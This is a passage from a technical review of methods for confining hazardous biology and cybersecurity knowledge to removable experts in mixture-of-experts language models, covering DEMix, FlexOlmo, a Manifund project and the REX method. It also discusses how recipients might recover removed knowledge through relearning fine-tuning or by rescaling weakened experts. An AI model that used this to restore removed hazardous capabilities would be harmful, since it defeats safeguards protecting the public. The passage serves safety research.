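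## Can a mixture-of-experts model be pretrained with removable experts for chosen subjects?

SGTM and GRAM confine knowledge of a subject to neurons or modules that the developer sets aside in a dense model. A mixture-of-experts model already has many separate MLPs, so a developer could reserve a few experts for the subject before training, train them on labelled text and delete them later. EMO and MONET show that experts can specialise by subject without labels, but the developer then has to find the right ones after training. For EMO, Ai2 reports that a single example with a few worked demonstrations was enough to find a group of experts sufficient for a task.

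### What changes when the reserved unit is an expert

In SGTM's full model, the reserved neurons run on every token, whereas an expert runs only when the router selects it. During training, the developer can override the router and send every document labelled "virology" to the virology experts. A user's question has no label, so a learned router must identify the subject from the token's vector. If the router sends virology questions to general experts, the full model can't use what the virology experts learned. If it sends other text to the virology experts, deleting them harms the model's performance on that text. GRAM avoids these routing errors because an operator decides which modules are on.

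A router trained without labels may group text in ways that don't help with removal. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes a randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. The expert activates on words for injuries, such as "bruised" and "blister", but also on computer code, legal citations, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

Most mixture-of-experts models also use several experts for each token. If a developer reserved one expert in each layer of OLMoE for virology, every virology token would still pass through seven others, and ordinary training would update all eight. The developer would have to mask the gradients of the other seven or reserve at least eight experts, which is an eighth of the layer, for a subject that may make up less than 1% of the training text.

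Load balancing also makes it harder to reserve an expert for a rare subject. If OLMoE's experts were used evenly, each would process 12.5% of all tokens. Virology made up about 0.25% of the text in Roland and colleagues' more realistic experiment. An expert that processed all of the virology text and nothing else would get a fiftieth of its even share, and the load-balancing term would push general text into it until the shares were closer. Applying the term to more text at once, as Falke and colleagues did, helps when each subject is common enough to give its experts roughly an even share. For a rare subject, the developer would probably have to exempt the reserved experts from the term.

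Even when some experts are reserved for one subject, the attention layers, the embeddings and any shared expert also process text on every subject. If these shared parts learn from virology text, deleting the virology experts won't remove what they learned.

### DEMix and its expert for each source of text

An early design avoided most of these problems by doing without a learned router. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, replaced every MLP in a transformer with eight experts, one for each of eight sources of text, such as medical papers, US court opinions and Reddit comments. During training, the document's label determines the gate weights:

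gⱼ = 1 if expert j belongs to the document's source, and 0 otherwise

Every token of a medical paper passes only through the medical expert, so the other experts learn nothing from it. The model was trained on equal amounts of text from each source, so it needed no balancing term.

For text without a label, Gururangan and colleagues run all the experts and combine them, using Bayes' rule to estimate where the text came from:

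weight of expert j = prior for j × p(text so far | expert j) ÷ sum of the same product over all experts

If the medical expert gave the text so far four times the probability that the news expert gave it, with equal priors and no other expert close, their weights would be about 0.8 and 0.2. For real Reddit comments, the model put about 80% of the weight on the Reddit expert, 11% on the general web expert and 8% on a news expert. For research papers on COVID-19, a source the model had not trained on, the weight was spread over the medical expert and two news experts. Deleting the medical expert would therefore leave part of what the model uses to process text about viruses.

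To test removal, Gururangan and colleagues disabled one expert at a time in their smallest model, which has 512 million total parameters and uses 125 million when a single expert is active. They compared the result with a model they had retrained with old books from Project Gutenberg in place of that expert's training source. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

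| Source removed | Full model | Expert disabled | Retrained without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight sources | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Disabling the expert for court opinions raised loss on them by 91% as much as never training on them did. For medical papers, the figure was 71%. The shared attention layers and embeddings had also trained on medical papers, and probably account for much of the difference. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that most learning specific to a source happens in its expert, but warn that forgetting can't be guaranteed because some parameters are shared. On news and general web pages, the model with an expert disabled did worse than the one retrained without that source. This may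 be partly because the retrained model still had eight experts, while the other had seven.

These results cover only the source whose expert was disabled, but a comparison in a larger model suggests how much perplexity would rise on the other sources. With 1.3 billion parameters in use for each expert, Gururangan and colleagues measured perplexity on each source with all eight experts combined and with only that source's expert. Going from eight experts to one raised perplexity from 9.1 to 9.2 on medical papers and from 28.1 to 30.6 on Reddit comments, and left it at 6.7 on court opinions. Disabling any one of the other experts should therefore raise perplexity only a little on a distinctive source, and somewhat more on a source that resembles the one removed.

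Keeping the sources in separate experts became less beneficial as the models grew. In the smallest model, using one labelled expert gave an average perplexity of 18.4, compared with 19.9 for a dense model trained on the same balance of sources. In the largest, it gave 13.8, slightly worse than the dense model's 13.6, though combining the experts lowered the DEMix model's perplexity to 13.4. The DEMix and dense models use the same number of parameters for each token, so the DEMix models are several times larger in total. Gururangan and colleagues did not repeat the removal test in the table at larger sizes, so it is unclear whether the shared layers of larger models would hold more or less of each source.

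DEMix labels are also much easier to get than labels for dangerous knowledge, because they record only which collection a document came from. When Cloud and colleagues gave a DEMix-style model unlabelled forget text, the general MLP learned it.

Gururangan and colleagues kept new text from changing the shared layers. After the main training, they froze the whole model and trained an additional expert on a new source, starting from a copy of the most suitable existing expert. Deleting the new expert restores the earlier model exactly, because nothing else has changed.

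### FlexOlmo and data that owners can withdraw

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a much larger model on the same principle. Their aim was to let organisations contribute to a language model without handing over their data, and to let users leave out any contribution later. Training has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary dense model of 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of public web text.
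2. Give each data owner a copy. The owner adds a second expert to every layer, copied from the public model's MLP, and trains it on 50 billion tokens of private data. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen.
3. Combine the public expert and all the owners' experts into one mixture-of-experts model.

Every new expert is trained alongside the same frozen public expert, so experts trained separately from one another all learn to work with it. In a trial with four experts, the average score over a range of tests was 46.7% with this procedure and 38.8% without it.

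The router is also built from separate pieces, with one row of its matrix for each expert. A row starts as the average embedding (a vector summarising content) of documents from the owner's data, and the owner fine-tunes it together with the expert. To combine the experts, Shi and colleagues stack these rows, and they can remove an expert by deleting its row. Each owner trains the router to choose only between their own expert and the public one, so Shi and colleagues subtract a constant from each new expert's score to stop it being selected too often in the combined model.

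The final model has eight experts, four of which process each token, and 37 billion total parameters, of which 20 billion are active. Datasets of news, mathematics, computer code and Reddit posts, among others, stood in for private data. Even without labels, the router tended to send mathematical text to the mathematics expert, although it often selected the public expert as well.

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. This was a weak test of lost knowledge, because another language model graded the writing, and the public model already scored 76.0 before any news expert existed, compared with 80.7 for the full model. Mathematics would have been a more demanding choice because there was much more to remove. The public model scored 8.2% in mathematics, and the full model scored 48.5%.

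The stronger evidence comes from the design. Only an owner's expert and its router row train on that owner's data, so deleting them leaves no weights that learned from it. A relearning test could then recover only what a model trained without the data would also learn. One minor qualification is that Shi and colleagues improved the finished router by tuning all its rows together on public text chosen to resemble the private sets, so the remaining rows slightly reflect what the owners' data looked like. Skipping this step lowered the average score from 52.4% to 51.3%.

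The guarantee covers a set of data, but a safety team wants to remove a subject. Facts about viruses in the public web text would stay in the public expert after the virology expert was removed. To confine virology to one expert, the developer would have to find all the text about it before training the public model, and any document that the classifier missed would train the permanent part of the model. FlexOlmo therefore depends on its labels as much as data filtering does. The reserved parameters of SGTM and GRAM can absorb missed text, but FlexOlmo's private experts can't, because they don't exist yet when the public model trains.

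Training the experts separately also gave a lower score than training on all the data together. In the four-expert trial, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8%, while an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data averaged 51.5% but used about twice the computation. With equal computation, and so half the data, the ordinary model averaged 46.3%. Each removable expert in FlexOlmo is also large, at about 4.3 billion parameters, or roughly 60% of the size of the original model. Adding seven of them increased the model from 7 billion to 37 billion parameters. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter experiment, each GRAM module was about 6% of the size of the model.

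### Patel and Radford's medical experts

The most direct test of the idea so far is a project by Krishna Patel, mentored by the former OpenAI researcher Alec Radford, that applies gradient routing to a mixture-of-experts model during pretraining. The aim is to store dangerous knowledge in designated experts with few changes to how developers already train such models. The project used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The reported results come from a funding application, *Expanding proven isolation techniques to high-risk capability domains*, on the charitable funding site Manifund. Patel and Radford do not appear to have published a paper on the project as of October 2026, so the claims cannot be checked.

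According to the application, deleting the medical experts from a 1.2-billion-parameter model made it as poor at medicine as a baseline trained with about 250,000 times less computation, or a compute ratio of 0.000004 in Roland and colleagues' terms. After the model's outputs were adjusted to medical text, it matched a baseline trained with about 62,500 times less computation, a ratio of 0.000016.

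Such a ratio is easier to picture as a smaller model trained on less text. If a developer shrinks parameters and tokens by the same factor, dividing the computation by 250,000 means dividing each by 500. Suppose the full baseline had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 24 billion tokens. The matching baseline would have 2.4 million parameters and train on 48 million tokens. The adjusted figure would correspond to 4.8 million parameters and 96 million tokens. Models this small barely produce coherent English and are even less able to give medical advice.

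The ratios look more extreme than the change in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Suppose every doubling of computation lowers the loss on medical text by 3.5%, and the full baseline reaches a loss of 2.00. A baseline trained with 250,000 times less computation, or about 18 fewer doublings, would have a loss of 3.79. With 62,500 times less, or about 16 fewer doublings, the loss would be 3.53. In both cases the loss less than doubles, even though nearly all the computation has been removed.

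Even so, the claimed effect is surprisingly large. Rathi and Radford's medical filters gave factors of about 30 when filtering whole documents and more than 7,000 when filtering individual words. A different choice of test text may explain some of the gap, but deleting experts can also do damage beyond removing knowledge. If the router has learned to send medical tokens to the deleted experts, those tokens must go to experts that have rarely processed similar ones, or to none. Adjusting the outputs would correct only part of this damage.

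According to the application, deletion also raised the loss on other subjects by less than 0.02 nats, the usual unit of loss. This would lower the typical probability of the correct next token by at most about 2%. If the figure is right, the medical experts contributed little to predictions on other text, and the project largely overcame the pressure from load balancing. The application does not explain how it handled the balancing term, or say whether 1.2 billion is the model's total or active parameter count.

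Two other claims address questions that the experiments on dense models left open. Isolation reportedly became stronger as the models grew, as it did for SGTM, but the application gives no sizes or figures for the smaller models. Training with only some of the text labelled reportedly worked better than training with all of it labelled, which Patel thinks probably shows resistance to labelling errors. This result would mean that the router sent unlabelled medical text to the medical experts often enough for absorption to work. DEMix's fixed routing could not do this.

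In the relearning test, restoring the model's performance on questions from the US medical licensing exam took about 500 million tokens of medical text, with all weights trainable. This is more informative than the compute ratio, because a routing fault should be quick to repair, while missing knowledge takes longer to learn. But the application does not include this figure for a filtered model. Shilov and colleagues could judge SGTM's 92 million tokens only because they gave filtered models the same test. If a filtered model also needed about 500 million tokens, the deletion would be as thorough as filtering. If it needed several billion, much of the medical knowledge would still have been in the remaining weights.

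An attacker could collect that much text without great difficulty. The medical papers in Gururangan and colleagues' training set came to 9.5 billion words. Text on dangerous virology is much rarer than text on general medicine, so the same amount would be harder to find, but a model might also need less of it. Patel planned to test virology, nuclear knowledge and larger models next, and said the project was most likely to fail through incomplete isolation in these more complex subjects.

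## Can hazardous knowledge be moved into removable experts in a model that is already trained?

SGTM, GRAM, DEMix, and Patel and Radford's project control where knowledge goes while a model is first learning it, so they can't help a developer whose model has already learned dangerous biology. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts), a method for models that are already trained. It adds new experts to a finished mixture-of-experts model, trains the router to use them for hazardous text, and deletes them before release.

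### How REX works

REX first counts how often the router selects each expert on two bodies of text. The hazardous text is the biology or cybersecurity forget set that accompanies WMDP, and the general text comes from FineWeb-Edu. For each expert i in a layer, it computes

Δᵢ = share of hazardous tokens that use expert i − share of general tokens that use expert i

and selects the eight experts with the largest differences. Suppose one expert processes 40% of hazardous tokens and 38% of general ones, while another processes 15% and 3%. The first handles more hazardous text, but REX prefers the second because its difference is 12 points instead of 2. Copying the first would mostly duplicate general abilities.

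REX then copies each selected expert and its router row, adding a little random noise, to make eight new hazardous experts. In Qwen3.5, this raises the number of routed experts per layer from 256 to 264. REX also scales down the eight originals, by half in the biology experiment on Qwen3.5. Jin and colleagues explain that originals at full strength would compete with the copies for hazardous tokens, and that setting them to zero would severely damage general ability.

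Next comes further training on both kinds of text, under these rules:

| Training text | Experts that can run | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All | Hazardous experts and routers |
| General | Original experts only | Original experts and routers |

The attention layers, embeddings and shared experts stay frozen. On general text, REX sets the router scores of the hazardous experts to minus infinity before the router selects experts, so the model has to predict ordinary text without them.

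The rules resemble SGTM's, except that REX's original experts have already learned the hazardous material. The masks only stop these experts from learning more of it from the forget set, and Jin and colleagues rely on training with other text to make them forget what they already know. REX also has no unlabelled category. Any biology in FineWeb-Edu trains the original experts while the hazardous experts are off, so the hazardous experts can't absorb it at this stage.

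Two extra losses steer the router. The mass loss concerns z, the share of a token's gate weight that goes to hazardous experts. Writing z̄ for its average over tokens and layers, the loss is

λ_h · max(0, τ_h − z̄) on hazardous text
λ_s · max(0, z̄ − τ_s) on general text

where τ_h is a floor, τ_s is a ceiling, and the two λ values are weights. For biology in Qwen3.5, the floor was 0.75 with a weight of 6. If the hazardous experts received 60% of the gate weight on hazardous text, the loss would be 6 × 0.15 = 0.9. The ceiling was 0.02 with a weight of 1, so a share of 5% on general text would add only 0.03.

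A hazardous expert can meet the ceiling and still be among the selected eight with a tiny gate weight. The rank loss therefore pushes the router scores of hazardous experts below the selection threshold on general text. It is the average of

max(0, δ − (s_K − h_max))

where h_max is the highest score of any hazardous expert, s_K is the lowest score that would win a place among the selected original experts, and δ is a margin. Suppose s_K is 1.50, h_max is 1.45 and δ is 0.1. The gap is 0.05, half of the required margin, so the loss is 0.05. This loss matters because the mask on general text applies only during this stage of training. When someone uses the full model, the router is free to select any expert.

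The training objective is the sum of the ordinary next-token loss, the mass loss, and 30 times the rank loss. After this training, Jin and colleagues ablate the hazardous experts and their router rows. They then run a light RMU on the remaining experts in three early layers to suppress hazardous knowledge that the ablation missed.

According to an appendix, the learning rate of the hazardous experts was zero in four of the six experiments, including both on Qwen3.5. In those four, the hazardous experts remained slightly noisy copies of the originals, and hazardous text trained only the routers. REX therefore moved knowledge in these runs by copying the original experts, sending hazardous text to the copies, and weakening the originals.

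### Results on three models

Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. All three use eight routed experts per token. Gemma has 128 routed experts in each of its 30 layers and a dense MLP that runs for every token. Intern-S2 is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5, according to InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, so the three models are not fully independent tests. They are also close in size, so the results provide no evidence about scale within this architecture.

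The table compares each original model with the finished REX model, with and without its hazardous experts. These scores were measured after the RMU cleanup.

| Model and subject | WMDP: original | WMDP: with hazardous experts | WMDP: without them | MMLU: original | MMLU: with hazardous experts | MMLU: without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
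| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | 85.0% | 82.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 74.3% | 72.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 46.5% | 28.2% | 82.4% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% | 85.0% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 38.9% | 29.4% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 71.9% |

For biology in Qwen3.5, ablation lowered the WMDP score by 48.4 points and MMLU by 2.9. The earlier steps had already lowered MMLU from 82.4% to 80.1%, so the released model scored 5.2 points below the original on MMLU. The abstract reports a drop of less than 3 points, which counts only the ablation step.

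Most of the lost MMLU points were in related subjects. In Qwen3.5, the score on ten biology and health subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while the score on everything else fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. Removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered the score on four computer science subjects by 15 to 23 points, depending on the model, but MMLU as a whole barely changed because those subjects make up only 3% of its questions. Jin and colleagues see this pattern as a sign that general ability survives, which is fair, but the models would be noticeably worse for a medical student or programmer. The worst general damage was in Gemma, where removing cybersecurity knowledge cut the GSM8K mathematics score from 71.4% to 53.6%.

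A developer could also keep the hazardous experts and offer the full model to vetted users. After the fine-tuning described below, the full models scored only 2 to 6 points lower on WMDP than the original models given the same fine-tuning. REX is therefore more suitable for producing two versions of a model than the stricter form of SGTM, whose full model had learned little biology.

There is some evidence that WMDP scores also reflect knowledge more dangerous than the public questions test. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), two dense models each had similar accuracy on the public biology questions and on 122 private ones that the benchmark's developers considered too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on the two sets remained similar after unlearning. That test used an older unlearning method, and Jin and colleagues do not report scores on the private questions.

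### What the random-expert control shows

Deleting eight experts from every layer might lower a score regardless of what they contained. To check this, Jin and colleagues took the Intern-S2 biology model before cleanup and deleted eight random original experts per layer, keeping the hazardous ones. The WMDP-Bio score averaged 78.9% over five random selections, almost the same as the 79.4% before deletion. Deleting the hazardous experts instead lowered it to 64.3%. MMLU was about 82% in both cases.

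The control rules out a general effect of deleting that many experts, but it is easy to pass. In the biology experiments, the hazardous experts received 65% to 76% of the gate weight on hazardous text. The 256 original experts shared the rest, so eight random ones would have received about 1% together. Other work also suggests that random deletion should do little. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed up to seven of the eight experts selected for a token in OLMoE, one layer at a time. The median rise in loss was less than 0.02 nats in every layer tested.

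A more demanding control would delete the eight source experts from the original model before any further training. Even before relocation, the new copies received 17% to 27% of the gate weight on biology text. Comparing this deletion with REX's own would show how much REX's training adds beyond a good choice of experts.

Routing was less well separated in cybersecurity, where the hazardous experts received only 35% to 47% of the gate weight on cybersecurity text, well below the mass loss's floor of 65% or 75%. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the smaller forget set, which provided about 7 million tokens of hazardous text for relocation, compared with about 160 million in biology. The hazardous experts also sometimes received too much of the gate weight on general text. In the Intern-S2 biology model, their share was 20.2%, ten times the ceiling, although deleting them lowered the MMLU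 score by less than a point.

### How much is localisation and how much is cleanup?

Scores after each step show that most of the fall in WMDP comes from RMU, not from deleting experts. The last column gives the result of applying the same cleanup directly to the original model.

| Model and subject | Original | After relocation | After ablation | After ablation and cleanup | Cleanup only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
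| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 81.8% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 41.6% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 79.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 76.2% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 57.6% | 43.2% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 57.9% | 45.1% | 26.3% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 49.6% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 30.9% |

Of the 50.8 points removed for biology in Qwen3.5, ablation accounts for 18.9 and cleanup for 30.5. Ablation's share ranges from 7% in Gemma to 49% in Qwen3.5, both for cybersecurity. Relocation does not change the attention layers or shared experts, so some knowledge can be expected to remain.

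The much larger figure of 48.4 points is the rise from 32.4% to 80.8% when the hazardous experts were put back after cleanup. Jin and colleagues conclude that those experts store the hazardous knowledge, but the experiment can't distinguish knowledge in them from knowledge elsewhere that the cleanup had made inaccessible. The cleanup changed experts only in layers 7 to 9. The other 37 layers had the same weights as the ablated model that scored 62.9%, so they probably still contained a good deal of biology. Putting the hazardous experts back lets biology tokens bypass most of the altered experts, and the later layers may then receive hidden states they can use. Putting the hazardous experts back only in layers 7 to 9 would help to separate the two explanations.

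Intern-S2 gives a clearer sign that the cleanup hides knowledge. Its biology score fell from 79.4% before cleanup to 61.9% after it, even with the hazardous experts back in place. Fine-tuning without life-science text then raised the score to 78.6%.

Jin and colleagues also left out parts of the relocation procedure to see which ones mattered. They ran these tests on biology in Intern-S2 and measured the results before cleanup.

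| Version of REX | WMDP-Bio with hazardous experts | WMDP-Bio after ablation | MMLU after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.4% | 64.3% | 82.3% |
| No mask on router scores for general text | 80.7% | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| No routing losses | 84.0% | 70.2% | 83.6% |
| Gradient masking only | 84.2% | 68.4% | 83.3% |

The complete method had the lowest biology score after ablation, but its routing losses seem to have weakened biology knowledge throughout the model more than they moved it into the removable experts. Ablation removed 15.8 points with gradient masking alone and 15.1 with the complete method, so adding the mask and the routing losses did not make the removable part larger. These additions lowered the score with the hazardous experts in place by about 5 points, and most of that reduction remained after ablation. Jin and colleagues conclude that both additions help to move knowledge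 out of the original experts, but the mask made little difference, and without the routing losses it was associated with a slightly worse result. With one run per version, differences of a point or two could be chance.

### Nine unlearning baselines, before and after fine-tuning

The baselines include gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU, which are described above. Of the other five, SimNPO is a form of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison. PDU pushes the model's predictions on hazardous text towards equal probabilities while limiting its error on general text. CEU, WGA and SatImp either change how gradient ascent treats individual tokens or replace its objective. Jin and colleagues excluded a method from the comparison if it reduced any of four general scores to less than half its original value.

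Before fine-tuning, REX had the lowest WMDP score of the usable methods in three of the six experiments and was within 5 points of the lowest in the other three. For biology in Qwen3.5, it scored nearly 12 points below RMU but lowered MMLU by 5.2 points, while RMU left MMLU unchanged. RMU might have removed more hazardous knowledge if Jin and colleagues had accepted the same loss in MMLU. None of the nine baselines was designed for a mixture-of-experts model. The comparison omits SEUF, TRACE and Zhu and colleagues' GRIP, so it is unknown whether REX would outperform unlearning methods that control for routing.

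Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, the kind of text that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. Several baselines lost most of their effect. These are the WMDP-Bio scores before and after:

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.2% → 84.0% | 83.4% → 84.5% | 78.9% → 78.8% |
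| REX | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |
| RMU | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| PDU | 47.8% → 81.8% | 54.8% → 82.7% | 69.4% → 78.5% |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% → 82.2% | 66.9% → 83.0% | 28.6% → 77.4% |
| NPO | 76.4% → 76.0% | 76.9% → 77.6% | 65.0% → 67.8% |

They summarise the change as the share of the removal that survives:

share kept = (original score − score after fine-tuning) ÷ (original score − score before fine-tuning)

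In Qwen3.5, REX kept 40.4 of the 50.8 points it had removed (83.2 − 42.8 out of 83.2 − 32.4), or about 80%. RMU kept 4.9 of 39.1, or about 13%. REX kept 83% in Gemma but only 53% in Intern-S2. This measure can make a weak method look strong. For example, NPO scored 100% in Qwen3.5, though it had removed little.

The rebound after RMU is very unlikely to be new learning, because Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science text from the fine-tuning data. But fine-tuning doesn't always cause a rebound. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), unlearned models still scored well below the original on both biology and cybersecurity after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. The rebound probably depends on the amount and kind of fine-tuning and the strength of the unlearning.

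### The order of fine-tuning and removal

The comparison gave REX an advantage. Jin and colleagues put the hazardous experts back before fine-tuning and ablated them again afterwards, but they did not repeat the unlearning on the baseline models after fine-tuning them.

For a developer preparing a model for release, fine-tuning before deleting the hazardous experts is a real feature of REX. Jin and colleagues argue that the router sends text related to the hazardous subject to the hazardous experts, so deleting those experts also removes what they learned from it. This would be absorption in a mixture-of-experts model, since no labels or masks direct the updates at this stage. But a developer who preferred RMU could also fine-tune first and unlearn last. Jin and colleagues did not test RMU in that order, which would avoid the rebound before release.

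The advantage of fine-tuning with the hazardous experts present may also come partly from suppression that fine-tuning leaves in place. While those experts are present, biology-related tokens can bypass many of the experts that the cleanup altered, so fine-tuning would do less to repair the altered experts. Ablating the hazardous experts afterwards would send those tokens back through the altered ones. The low score would then partly reflect the remaining suppression, which a recipient could later undo.

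### What a recipient could recover

People who download the released model can't restore the deleted experts when they fine-tune it. One of Jin and colleagues' additional experiments comes close to this situation. After ablation and cleanup, they fine-tuned the REX model on the same 250 million tokens without restoring the hazardous experts. The table compares the result with those of the usual REX procedure and the baseline that scored lowest after fine-tuning.

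| Model and subject | REX, experts removed after fine-tuning | REX, fine-tuned without the experts | Lowest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 42.8% | 63.0% | 76.0% (NPO) |
| Intern-S2, biology | 55.0% | 64.6% | 75.6% (SimNPO) |
| Gemma 4, biology | 41.3% | 55.7% | 60.8% (RMU) |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 27.3% | 35.9% | 40.6% (RMU) |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 29.8% | 35.9% | 40.1% (PDU) |
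| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 34.0% | 35.7% | 35.5% (PDU) |

The middle column is the fair comparison with the baselines. REX still did best in five of the six experiments and was level with PDU in the sixth, but its lead in those five shrank from up to 33 points to about 4 to 13. It kept 40% of the removal in Qwen3.5 biology, down from 80%, and kept 35% in Intern-S2 and 51% in Gemma.

After fine-tuning, the two related models' biology scores returned almost exactly to their levels before the RMU cleanup. Qwen3.5 scored 62.9% after ablation alone and 63.0% after fine-tuning, while Intern-S2 scored 64.3% and 64.6%. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning undid the cleanup but not the effect of deleting the experts. Ablation accounted for the smaller part of the initial removal, but its effect appears to last. The other experiments fit this explanation less well, since their scores stayed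 7 to 14 points below the level after ablation alone.

Another control supports this. When Jin and colleagues applied the cleanup to the original Qwen3.5 and fine-tuned the result, its biology score rose from 41.6% to 78.8%. After the same cleanup and fine-tuning, the model with deleted experts scored about 63%, nearly 16 points lower. Deleting experts therefore removed something this amount of general fine-tuning could not restore, although 63% is still far above guessing.

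Someone who wanted the hazardous knowledge would fine-tune the model on biology, and none of the paper's experiments do this. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes relearning as the most practically relevant threat to open-weight models. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), researchers fine-tuned versions of the dense Llama 3 8B that had been through various unlearning methods. They trained directly on about 1,000 WMDP biology questions and tested on 255 others. None of the methods prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates.

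REX might do better in such a test, because the released file doesn't contain the deleted experts. But it does contain weakened versions of the original experts that REX copied, along with attention layers and shared experts that relocation never changed. Nobody has tested whether scaling the weakened experts back up would recover some of the biology. Jin and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the finished assistant model after its final ablation, so the 42.8% score for Qwen3.5 applies only to the model as released.

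A relearning test of REX would also need a comparison with a similar mixture-of-experts model trained on filtered data, to separate recovered knowledge from new learning. In the Llama experiment, the original model answered 51% of the held-out questions correctly, but the researchers continued fine-tuning until accuracy passed 60% or the model's general predictions deteriorated badly. Some of the gain must have been new learning or practice with the test format.
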